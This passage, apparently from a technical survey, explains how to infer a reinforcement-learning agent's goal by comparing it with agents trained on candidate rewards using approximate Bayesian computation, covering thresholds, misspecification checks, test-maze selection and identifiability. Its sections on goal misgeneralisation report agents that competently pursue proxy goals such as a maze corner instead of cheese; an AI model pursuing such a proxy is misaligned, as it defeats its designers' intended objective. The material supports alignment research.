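If the target were one of these samplers, its final learned reward would be an obvious candidate, but new agents trained on that reward (relearners) might behave very differently from the target. A large distance therefore doesn't rule out a reward that changed while the target was training. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards were simple. In a smaller grid, training the sampler for longer didn't noticeably worsen the relearners' performance.

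### Choosing the threshold

Approximate Bayesian computation counts the agents that fall within the threshold instead of using the mean, median or best run. The count also corrects for spread, because when a reward's agents scatter widely, few of them land near any particular target. Suppose a new seed replaces the failed "red cross" run in the example with two crosses and gives a share of 0.82. The probabilities in brackets assume that the three rewards were equally likely beforehand.

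| Threshold | Red cross | Any cross | Mostly red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.07 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.15 | 5 of 5 (45%) | 1 of 5 (9%) | 5 of 5 (45%) |
| 1 | 5 of 5 (33%) | 5 of 5 (33%) | 5 of 5 (33%) |

A looser threshold accepts more agents but biases the result towards the prior. At a threshold of 0.02, the whole result depends on one run that matched by chance. At 0.15, the threshold is too loose to separate "red cross" from "mostly red", and at 1 the data have no effect.

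The trade-off remains with far more runs. Suppose a tight threshold accepts 3% of agents trained on the right reward and 1% of those trained on a wrong one. This three-to-one ratio would be good evidence if the investigator knew the rates exactly. But if the investigator estimates them from 100 runs on each reward, the wrong reward gets at least as many acceptances as the right one about 22% of the time. With a looser threshold that accepts 60% and 40%, the ratio is only 1.5, but this happens less than 1% of the time with the same number of runs.

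The reference scale is a sensible starting point. The investigator can set the threshold so that most pairs of agents trained on the same reward count as matches, then tighten it as long as enough agents remain. If the result changes a lot between neighbouring thresholds, as it does in the table, more runs are needed.

People often accept a fixed share of the simulations, such as the closest 1%. This fixes how many agents are accepted, but Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2019), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, point out that it measures closeness only in relative terms. The closest 1% may all be far from the target. They also show that a very small threshold can be harmful when nothing fits. In their example, the accepted values move away from the best fit and towards a region where the simulated statistics have at least three times the variance. With rewards, the same effect would favour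 the candidate with the noisiest training, because its agents occasionally come close to the target.

### Signs that no candidate fits

A set of candidates is misspecified if none of them, under any of the training procedures used, reproduces the target's behaviour. For ABC, what matters is whether they reproduce the chosen statistics. Frazier and colleagues write $b_0$ for the value the observed statistics approach as the data grow, and $b(\theta)$ for the value the simulated statistics approach under $\theta$. The smallest distance that any candidate can reach is then

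$$\epsilon^*=\inf_\theta d\big(b_0,b(\theta)\big)$$

If $\epsilon^*$ is above zero, no candidate fits, however much data there is. The paper's running example assumes the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1, when the real variance is larger. Adjusting the model's mean lets it match the sample average but not the sample variance, so if the real variance is 2, the smallest distance is 1.

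This definition needs some care with trained agents. Recording more episodes makes the estimate of one agent's statistics more precise, but it doesn't reduce the differences between agents trained on the same reward from different seeds. The target is also just one such agent, so it may be some distance from the average agent even under the right reward. A better sign of misspecification is a distance between the target and its nearest agent that is well above the distances on the reference scale. If agents trained on the same reward are rarely more than 0.16 apart and the target is 0.4 from its nearest agent, the right reward is probably missing from the list, or the training set-up is wrong.

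Statistics that the investigator left out of the distance can also reveal a misfit. Kelly and colleagues describe the general method, the posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the accepted candidates and tests whether the observations fall within their range. Eye movements revealed such a misfit in the menu-search model. In a maze, every accepted agent might reach the same objects as the target but take between 11 and 14 moves, while the target takes 23. The target may be avoiding open squares, which no candidate penalises, or it may just be clumsy. The best statistics to reserve for this check are therefore those that depend little on skill.

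The acceptance rate also helps show whether any value fits. Frazier and colleagues show that if some set of values for the $k$ unknowns fits, the share of accepted simulations falls roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^k$ as the threshold $\epsilon$ shrinks. With one unknown, such as the size of a penalty, a plot of the rate against $\epsilon$ is roughly a straight line. If nothing fits, the rate drops to almost zero once the threshold is below $\epsilon^*$, and the line bends. The rule holds while the threshold is large compared with the random variation in the statistics. In the normal example, with 100 observations and 25,000 simulations, the plot stayed fairly straight up to a true variance of about 1.33 and curved clearly above that.

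For a short list of goals there is no such $k$, so the investigator has to simulate the expected curve. They can pretend that one candidate-trained agent is the target, plot how many of the others fall within each threshold, and repeat this for every agent. If the real target's curve drops much earlier than all of these curves, the candidates probably don't fit. Frazier and colleagues recommend the same kind of benchmark, because the shape of the curve depends on the model.

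When the unknown is a number, comparing two versions of ABC gives a further test. Regression adjustment fits a line relating the accepted values to their simulated statistics and uses it to estimate what each value would have been if the statistics had matched exactly:

$$\tilde\theta_i=\theta_i-\hat\beta\cdot\big(S(x_i)-S(y)\big)$$

This usually improves accuracy when the model is right. When no value can match the observed statistics, the line extrapolates to a match that doesn't exist, and the two versions disagree. Frazier and colleagues set the threshold for too much disagreement at the 95th percentile of the disagreement across 100 data sets simulated from the assumed model. This test detected the wrong variance in 96% of trials when the real variance was 2 and in 99% when it was 3.

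The adjusted version should not be trusted once the test has indicated a problem. When the true variance was 3, its 95% credible intervals (ranges it gave 95% probability) contained the true mean only 46% of the time, compared with 91% for plain ABC.

None of these signs shows whether the reward or the training set-up is at fault, but a similar mismatch across every candidate suggests the set-up. For example, if all the agents wander more than the target by about the same amount, the algorithm is more likely to be the cause than the reward. Retraining a few of them with another algorithm would test this.

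### Adjustment parameters and robust ABC

Once it is clear that nothing fits, the next task is to find out which statistic is responsible. Frazier, Drovandi and Loaiza-Maya (2020), in *Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation*, add an unknown adjustment $\gamma_j$ to each simulated statistic:

$$S_j^{\text{adjusted}}(x)=S_j(x)+\gamma_j$$

The prior for each adjustment is concentrated near zero but has long tails. The algorithm draws a candidate and a set of adjustments, and keeps both if the adjusted statistics are close to the target's. If the candidates can match a statistic without adjustment, the accepted adjustments for that statistic stay near zero, as in the prior. Accepted values that move away from zero show that the candidates can't match the statistic, because only draws with a large adjustment were close enough to keep.

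For example, suppose the statistics are the share of red crosses and the episode length, each divided by its spread between seeds. If the agents trained on "red cross" match the target's share but finish 0.8 units too early, the accepted adjustments will centre near zero for the share and shift towards 0.8 for the length. The investigator then knows to look for why the target takes longer. Drawing adjustments requires no training, so the investigator can try thousands with each recorded agent, but this adds no evidence about training noise.

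Each adjustment adds an unknown, which makes matches rarer and the results less precise. Weerasinghe, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation*, reduce this problem by separating the statistics the model can match from those it might not. The first step narrows the range of candidates using only the statistics the model can match. The second step adds the others, with adjustments, and accepts a draw only if both groups are close enough. They also try a prior that gives each adjustment a 50% chance of being exactly zero, so that statistics that already match tend to stay unadjusted.

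The test used 50 data sets with two peaks and a model that can produce only one. The four statistics described location, spread, asymmetry and tail weight. Only the adjustment for tail weight moved clearly away from its prior, so the method identified which statistic was at fault. For the parameter that controls the tails, the 95% intervals from standard ABC never contained the best-fitting value, while those from robust ABC always did. But the robust posteriors were more than seven times as wide, and their intervals are probably wider than necessary, because they contained the value every time rather than 95% of the time.

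The scale of the prior affects what the method can detect. With the default in Weerasinghe and colleagues, an adjustment larger than 1 has a probability of about 0.0003, so a statistic that is off by 4 units would almost never be matched. They acknowledge that the right setting may depend on the scale of the statistics. The method also needs some trusted statistics. The investigator can look for these by checking whether the target's values fall within the range of the simulated agents' values.

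Robust ABC can stop one unmatched statistic from distorting the conclusions that the others support, but it can't supply a missing reward or explain why the statistic doesn't match. If that statistic was the best evidence of the goal, adjusting it discards that evidence. For example, if a target seeks red circles and every candidate rewards crosses, the adjustment compensates for the mismatch in shape, and only the large size of the adjustment shows that the target's goal isn't among the candidates.

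## Choosing the situations in which agents are compared

If two candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour in every test maze, no behavioural distance measured in those mazes can distinguish them, even with more training runs or a tighter threshold. For example, if each test maze contains only a red cross, agents trained on "red cross", "any cross" and "anything red" all walk to it by a short route. Their actions, visited squares, summary statistics and embeddings differ only by training noise. Changing the state weighting doesn't help, because the agents already agree on the squares being reweighted. The investigator needs mazes in which the three goals require different moves.

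### Goals that coincide during training

The mazes in which the target trained are often a bad place to test it, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. It pursues a proxy, a goal that coincided with the intended one during training.

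The mazes used to train the candidate agents now matter as much as the test mazes. If the investigator trains new agents on "cheese" with the cheese always in the corner, they will probably learn to seek the corner too, and will match the target in any test. If the cheese is placed randomly during training, they will follow it, and "corner" will be the closest candidate. Copying the target's training mazes helps to reconstruct which reward trained it, but to find out what goal the policy pursues, the investigator has to train the candidates in mazes where their rewards differ.

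Separating two candidate rewards sometimes takes a purpose-built environment. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually still ran to the end. Its goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall, which ordinary levels don't distinguish. The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "move right" as the goal.

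### Preferences between pairs of objects

Brown and Young tested agents far more systematically. Their training goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each red or black object, which gave 96 agents with two training stages. Another 190 agents had mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that did not affect the reward.

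Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24. The set included two shapes absent from training and a colour, green, that no training goal had. For each of the 276 pairs, the researchers recorded how often an agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time across 100 episodes. These three frequencies are a summary statistic, and the KL divergence between a target's frequencies and a candidate-trained agent's would serve as a behavioural distance.

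They then checked whether the choices were consistent from pair to pair. They gave each object $a$ a score $V_a$, using the Elo system from chess, in which the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_a-V_b)/400}}$$

The 89.73% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from fitting these scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicting which object it chose more often in each remaining pair. It excludes near-ties, where the two objects' choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Each training stage rewarded the agent for reaching only one object, so training did not require its choices between other objects to be this orderly.

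Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time. An investigator therefore can't assume that shape will matter more than colour, or the reverse, and should give the candidate-trained agents the same kind of network and images as the target.

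Agents often kept goals from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker one for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

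### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from the list of its training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers, $w$, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object has the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ marks its colour and shape and $S$ is a table, shared by all agents, that sets how strongly each feature responds to training and how far features affect one another. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

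$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The simulation adjusts $w$ by small steps that make the training goal more likely. An entropy term stops it once the goal's value is $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is another shared setting. Without distractors, a whole training stage on goal $g$ then amounts to one jump:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-v_g}{\lVert S^\top\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi_g$$

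The next stage starts from the new $w$, so earlier preferences persist. The jump is smaller if the goal already has a high value. With the published settings, the jump for learning red crosses is about half as large after training on red diamonds as it is from scratch, so the preference for crosses grows less. With the same settings, an agent trained only on red crosses and given a blue cross and a red diamond is predicted to reach the cross first in 56% of episodes, the diamond first in 12% and neither in 32%.

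The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed frequencies. For the last column, the researchers fitted the shared settings to agents with one training stage and tested the predictions on agents with two.

| Prediction | All agents | Two-stage agents only, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
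| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| One third for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

The bottom row is the lowest divergence that any set of consistent scores could reach, so the method closes about four fifths of the gap between guessing and that limit. In 87.71% of pairs, it also identified the object the agent reached more often. This figure drops to 79.03% when the frequencies exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Excluding them can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the lower figure presumably includes more pairs in which the agent usually ran out of time and a few episodes decided the result.

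The row that uses only the last stage is the worrying one for goal inference, because an investigator who trains fresh agents on the target's final reward also leaves out the earlier stages. If the target learned blue diamonds before red crosses, agents trained only on "red cross" will match it in mazes with red crosses but differ from it in mazes with blue objects or diamonds. The investigator might then reject "red cross" or, with too few test objects, accept it and miss the older goal.

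Training the candidates in two stages would fix this, but with 12 possible first goals and 8 second ones, there would be 96 histories to try. Training each candidate in a single stage, with a reward for both objects, would take less compute. Since ignoring the order of the stages hardly worsened the predictions, this may be close enough when the two goals share no feature, although Brown and Young did not train such agents. They found that order matters when the goals share a feature. They also trained each agent with only one seed, so we can't tell from their data how many of the differences between two histories are training noise.

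### How rarely two goals need to differ

A target may have learned the proxy even if it saw some mazes that separate the proxy from the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many such mazes it takes to prevent this. They call a maze "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for the proxy but not for the true reward. They built three environments on 13-by-13 grids.

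| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese lies elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish are apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 |

They trained agents on the true reward with different shares of distinguishing mazes, from 0.001% to 10%, and compared how well the agents did in distinguishing mazes. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents pursued the proxy until the share of distinguishing mazes reached about 10% in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped greatly.

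A few distinguishing mazes may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the proxy. If the reward per episode is at most 1 and 1% of mazes are distinguishing, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 per episode on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can therefore produce such an agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods based on regret, which is the gap between an agent's score in a maze and the best possible score. These methods replay the mazes with the highest regret instead of drawing mazes at random. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the methods keep replaying those mazes. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The most flexible method also edits mazes to make similar ones.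 When given the exact best scores, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes. In the keys and chests environment, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best scores from the highest score seen so far.

The researchers set these shares, so the results show that random test mazes can hide a difference between goals, but not how often goals differ in practice. If two goals require different behaviour in only 1% of mazes, the total variation between the agents' outcomes, averaged over all mazes, is at most 0.01 even if the agents never agree in that 1%, and sampling error could easily be larger.

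Agents trained on a candidate reward can also learn a proxy for it. For example, suppose agents are rewarded for reaching cheese in mazes where the cheese is in the corner 95% of the time. They may learn to go to the corner and still score about 95% of the maximum reward, so they would pass the usual check for failed training. Measuring their score only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere would expose the problem.

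Comparing agents in a single distinguishing maze is also not enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of one maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some agents found the cheese in some positions but not in others, and the number of successful positions grew with the share of distinguishing mazes in training. An agent with mixed results could look like a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker, depending on where the investigator put the cheese.

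### A rule for choosing test mazes

A good test maze makes agents trained on different rewards differ by more than agents trained on the same reward. For candidates $A$ and $B$ in maze $e$, the investigator can compute

$$r_e(A,B)=\frac{\bar d_e(A,B)}{\max\big(\bar d_e(A,A),\,\bar d_e(B,B)\big)}$$

The top is the average distance between an agent trained on $A$ and one trained on $B$. The bottom is the reference scale for training noise, measured in that maze, with a small minimum in case it is zero. A simple selection rule is then:

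1. Train several agents on each candidate, in mazes where the rewards differ.
2. Run them all in a large pool of possible test mazes.
3. Choose the maze in which the most pairs of candidates have a ratio above 2.
4. Set those pairs aside and repeat step 3 until no maze separates any of the remaining pairs.
5. Recompute the ratios with agents trained from new seeds, then run the target.

The cut-off of 2 matches the earlier condition that candidates must be more than twice as far apart as the target is from the correct candidate. Step 5 is needed because the highest ratios in a large pool are partly due to luck. The table shows hypothetical ratios for the three candidates used earlier, in mazes where each move reduces the reward by 0.1.

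| Objects in the maze | "Red cross" and "any cross" | "Red cross" and "anything red" | "Any cross" and "anything red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross and blue cross, equally far | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Blue cross near, red cross far | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Red circle near, red cross far | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Blue cross and red circle, equally far | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8 |

When two crosses are equally distant, the "any cross" reward gives an agent no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on the seed. Moving the blue cross closer gives every agent trained on "any cross" a reason to take it. In the last maze, "red cross" rewards neither object, so the choices of agents trained on it vary between runs. The rule picks the maze with the near blue cross and the maze with the near red circle, in either order, and together they separate all three pairs.

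If random mazes rarely separate two candidates, the investigator can search for mazes that do. One could adapt the regret-based methods by editing mazes at random and keeping those in which an agent trained on one candidate scores far below the maximum possible on the other. One could also use the latent policy gradient model to find promising pairs of objects before training any candidate, though only in environments as simple as the one the model was fitted to.

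The rule resembles a noisy version of one in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). They distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can separate them. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the environments tried so far. For instance, an agent that takes the shortest route to square x may also get a smaller reward at square y on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and the agent chooses y, then y is rewarding too, and the choice limits how much more x can be worth.

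Amin and Singh keep the set of all rewards consistent with the behaviour so far. For each possible next maze, they work out how much of the set the least informative behaviour would rule out, and choose the maze where this amount is largest. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best strategy. For example, if the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a given percentage of the original set's volume with 5 mazes, the greedy rule is guaranteed to come within one percentage point of it with 24.

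In their test, one square of a 10-by-10 grid had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was above 5, even for the best choice of maze and settings. After 25 mazes, this error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The researchers only approximated the greedy rule, by comparing ten sampled mazes in each round. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to infer rewards that carry over to new tasks.

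Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, so a single choice that contradicts a reward is enough to rule it out. Trained agents make mistakes, so the rule for test mazes compares differences with training noise. Amin and Singh's idea of choosing each maze based on the last result still applies. The investigator can drop candidates that clearly don't fit the target and look for the maze that best separates the rest, as long as the choice of maze depends only on how the agents trained on candidate rewards behave in it.

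### Incompetence in unfamiliar mazes

The mazes that best separate the candidates may be so unlike the target's training that the target fails in them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetent behaviour in new situations capability misgeneralisation, in contrast to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The two can look alike. For example, an agent stuck in a corner spends its time where a corner-seeker would, so a distance measure that compares visited squares could match it to the "corner" candidate.

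This is a good reason to check for competence, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliar mazes. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path through a small grid: an agent heading for a goal, which could be any open square, and a fixed policy with no goal, which they call a device. The agent explanation got a probability of 0.9999 when a policy reliably went to the wrong square, but only 0.07 when a policy had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They also mention using agents trained on each reward to define the probability of a path, but consider this intractable in practice.

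The Elo test is easier to apply to a larger maze. The investigator runs the target with many pairs of objects, fits scores to three quarters of the pairs and uses them to predict the target's choices in the rest. If the predictions are no better than chance, the target's choices in those mazes are poor evidence of a goal. Frequent time-outs are another warning, because the few remaining episodes may have ended as they did by accident.

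Passing the test shows that the choices are consistent, but the consistency may come from the network's quirks. In Brown and Young's fitted table, for example, training on crosses also slightly raises the value of green objects. A target trained on red crosses might therefore prefer green objects to some others quite reliably, without any reward for green. If the candidate-trained agents have the same kind of network, those trained on "red cross" will probably share this preference, so it won't make the right reward look like a worse match.

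## How the measure decides which goal is inferred

Even the best test mazes don't help much if the target's goal is missing from the list of candidates, because every candidate-trained agent then differs from the target in some way. One agent may reach the same object as the target using different moves, while another moves like the target but towards a different object. The behavioural distance measure determines which agent counts as closer, and therefore which goal is inferred.

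### The best-fitting reward

As before, $b_0$ is the limit of the target's summary statistics, and $b(\theta)$ is the limit for agents trained on reward $\theta$. The best-fitting reward is the candidate with the smallest distance between the two:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta d\big(b_0,b(\theta)\big)$$

Statisticians call this the pseudo-true parameter. If one candidate matches the target's statistics exactly, its distance is zero under every metric, so it is selected whichever metric is used. If no candidate matches exactly, changing the distance $d$ or the statistics in $b$ can change which candidate is selected.

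Kelly and colleagues review a theorem about this case, which Frazier and colleagues proved. As the data grow, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) puts almost all its probability on the best-fitting value, even though that value is wrong. Two different metrics will therefore lead to two different answers, except by coincidence. The theorem has four main conditions, given here in terms of rewards:

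- The statistics of the target, and those of each candidate, approach fixed values as the data accumulate.
- The threshold falls towards the smallest distance any candidate can reach, and stays slightly above it.
- The prior gives enough probability to candidates near the best fit.
- Only one candidate reaches the minimum. If several tie, the probability spreads over all of them.

Because of training noise, the condition about fixed values holds only if the investigator averages each candidate's statistics over more and more training runs. The theorem then describes comparing those averages with a single target.

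Ridgway (2017), in *Probably approximate Bayesian computation*, gives a version for finite data. He replaces the threshold with weights that shrink exponentially with distance, and bounds how far the weighted simulations' average statistics can be from the true ones. The bound is the smallest distance any candidate can reach, plus terms for random variation in the statistics and for a prior that gives little probability to values near the best fit. He notes that poorly chosen statistics can leave several best-fitting values.

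Calculating exact likelihoods would not remove the dependence on a measure. When the model is wrong, ordinary Bayesian inference concentrates on the parameter value that minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, although nobody chose that measure explicitly. Kelly and colleagues warn that this value may not be meaningful, especially when the data contain outliers.

### Two corridors and three rewards

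A small example shows how the choice of measure changes which goal is inferred. From a start state, an agent goes left or right into one of two corridors, each with eight cells and an object at the far end. In each cell it can walk or jump, and either action moves it one cell forward. An episode therefore takes nine moves in either direction. The target policy goes right and walks.

The investigator tries three candidate rewards:

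- Reward A pays for the left object and charges slightly for each jump.
- Reward B pays for the right object and charges slightly for each walking step.
- Reward C pays for either object and charges slightly for each jump.

Agents trained on A go left and walk, and those trained on B go right and jump. Agents trained on C walk, but C favours neither side, so half the runs learn to go left and half to go right. Suppose also that some training episodes start inside the corridors, so every agent has learned to cross both.

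The table gives averages over many training runs.

| Measure | A | B | C | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement on the target's states (higher is closer) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.94 | C |
| Total variation between visited states (lower is closer) | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 | B |
| Difference in episode length | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |

The target acts in nine states. An agent trained on A disagrees with it only at the start, so it matches 8 of the 9 actions, while an agent trained on B matches only the action at the start. Agents trained on C match 8 actions if they go left and all 9 if they go right. When the measure compares visited states instead of actions, an agent that goes left shares only the start with the target, so the total variation is 8/9, and an agent that goes right shares every state.

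An investigator who compares actions would infer that the target seeks either object and avoids jumping. Comparing visited states would instead lead to the inference that it seeks the right object and avoids walking. Comparing episode lengths would leave the investigator's prior unchanged.

The averages hide the fact that every run on C that goes right matches the target exactly, in its actions as well as its states. ABC judges each run separately, so it can use this fact. With equal prior probabilities and a threshold of zero, it gives:

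| Distance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on actions | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Visited states | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Episode length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The measures still favour different goals. The threshold also matters. With a disagreement limit of 0.2, ABC accepts every run trained on reward A or reward C and gives each reward a probability of 50%.

C could have produced this target, so strictly speaking the three candidates are not misspecified. If C did produce it, comparing visited states leads to the wrong reward. But the target could also come from a fourth reward function, D, that rewards the right object and penalises jumping. In that case both B and C are wrong. C treats walking correctly but also rewards an object that D does not, while B rewards the right object but treats walking incorrectly.

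### Testing the argument

The general argument has three premises:

1. No candidate reproduces the target's behaviour.
2. The inference favours the candidate with the smallest distance.
3. Different measures rank imperfect matches differently.

If all three hold, the inferred goal depends on the measure, and more data will not change that.

The investigator can respond by enlarging the set of candidates until one fits. This works well in the corridors, where every run on D matches the target on all three measures. D therefore has the smallest distance on each, although B ties with it on visited states and all four rewards tie on length. ABC on actions would give D a probability of 67% and C 33%. The remaining doubt is reasonable, since half of C's runs look exactly like D's.

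The investigator has to think of D first. The set of candidate rewards can also be made too large. For any target, there is a reward that gives +1 whenever an agent takes the action the target would take. Agents trained on it will match the target on every measure if training succeeds, but the reward only restates the policy and gives no basis for predicting behaviour in a new environment. Kelly and colleagues caution that adding complexity indiscriminately can obscure what a model shows. Bayesian inference normally penalises unnecessary complexity, but not reliably when the summary statistics are insufficient. A large set of rewards therefore needs a prior that favours simple ones.

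Whether any candidate fits also depends on the measure. In Frazier and colleagues' example, the model assumes a normal distribution with the wrong variance, but this does little harm if the sample mean is the only statistic. In the corridors, B reproduces the target's visited states perfectly, so on that measure it would pass the usual checks for misspecification, even though its agents jump at every step where the target walks.

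The premise that inference favours the smallest distance is true by definition if the investigator simply picks the nearest candidate. ABC satisfies it only in the limit and under the conditions above. With a finite threshold, it counts the runs that come close enough, which is why C keeps a third of the probability on visited states. Some variants depart from the minimum even in the limit. Regression adjustment, which corrects accepted values for their remaining mismatch, moves them to

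$$\tilde\theta^*=\theta^*-\beta_0^\top\big(b(\theta^*)-b_0\big)$$

where $\beta_0$ is the slope of the fitted line. Frazier and colleagues show that this value need not minimise the distance and can even lie outside the allowed range. A penalty that should be between −1 and 0 could come out as a bonus.

The last premise holds only when there is a trade-off. In the corridors, C is at least as close as A on every measure, so no measure ranks A above C. There is a trade-off between B and C, and their ranking depends on the measure. Similarly, measures based on actions and measures based on distances between states ranked the same routes differently in Fu and colleagues' five-path grid.

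Kelly and colleagues describe a statistical case with a similar reversal. The data come from a process whose volatility changes over time, but the assumed model is a moving average, in which each value is a new random shock plus $\theta$ times the previous shock. The statistics are the variance and the covariance between neighbouring values. In the model these approach $1+\theta^2$ and $\theta$, while in the data both are almost zero. No $\theta$ can match the variance, because $1+\theta^2$ is always at least 1.

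Plain ABC, with ordinary Euclidean distance, gives $\theta=0$, which is sensible because neighbouring values in the data are uncorrelated. Bayesian synthetic likelihood, which measures the mismatch relative to the variation in the simulated statistics, instead peaks at several values away from zero. Values of $\theta$ further from zero make the simulated statistics noisier, so a bigger gap can be fewer standard deviations. With 100 observations, the usual large-sample formula gives a gap of about 7.1 standard deviations for $\theta=0$ and 6.3 for $\theta=1$ or $-1$.

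If an investigator divides statistics by their spread between seeds and calculates that spread separately for each candidate, a reward with erratic training can look closer to the policy simply because its agents vary more. The investigator should use one common spread for all candidates.

### Would a fully informative measure settle it?

Another reply is that the measures disagree only because each leaves something out. Comparing visited states misses the difference between walking and jumping, and the average over actions barely changes with the choice of corridor. A measure that left nothing out might give a single right answer.

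Total variation between distributions of whole trajectories is such a measure, because it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the corridor example, it gives 1 for A, 1 for B and an average of 0.5 for C's runs. If C were not on the list, A and B would tie, because total variation counts any difference in a trajectory as a complete mismatch. KL divergence would not break the tie, since it is infinite for both. The Wasserstein distance could, but it needs a weight for each kind of difference. The investigator would have to decide how many jumps are as bad as one wrong corridor, because recordings of the target don't contain that number.

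A fully informative measure can show whether a match is exact. If no match is exact, someone still has to decide how much each kind of mismatch counts.

### Reward changes that behaviour does not reveal

Besides misspecification, the measure matters because several rewards may fit equally well, and some measures group more rewards together than others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged, so that even unlimited data could not reveal them. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data can only narrow it down to a set of rewards.

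Two kinds of change recur in their results. Potential shaping adds a term to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero where episodes end. In the corridors, let $\Phi$ be 1 in every cell on the right and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.99$. The agent then gets an extra 0.99 for entering the right corridor, loses 0.01 on each of the next seven moves, and loses 1 on the last. The discounted total is exactly zero. The new reward has the same optimal policies as the original, though someone reading it might think it favours the right corridor.

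The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. If an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, a reward of 1 in each cell is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
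| A policy that chooses better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's results |
| Trajectories from that policy | The same, and any change to moves that the agent can never reach |
| Total rewards of whole episodes | Shaping with $\Phi=0$ at the start, and any change to moves that the agent can never reach |

The formula in the second row makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action and more negative for worse ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy prefers better actions. Doubling the reward makes this policy choose the best actions more consistently, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can use the policy's mistakes to recover the reward's scale. Trained agents also make mistakes, but nobody knows a formula for them. Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer's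 model of how the data are generated is correct, and leave misspecification to future work.

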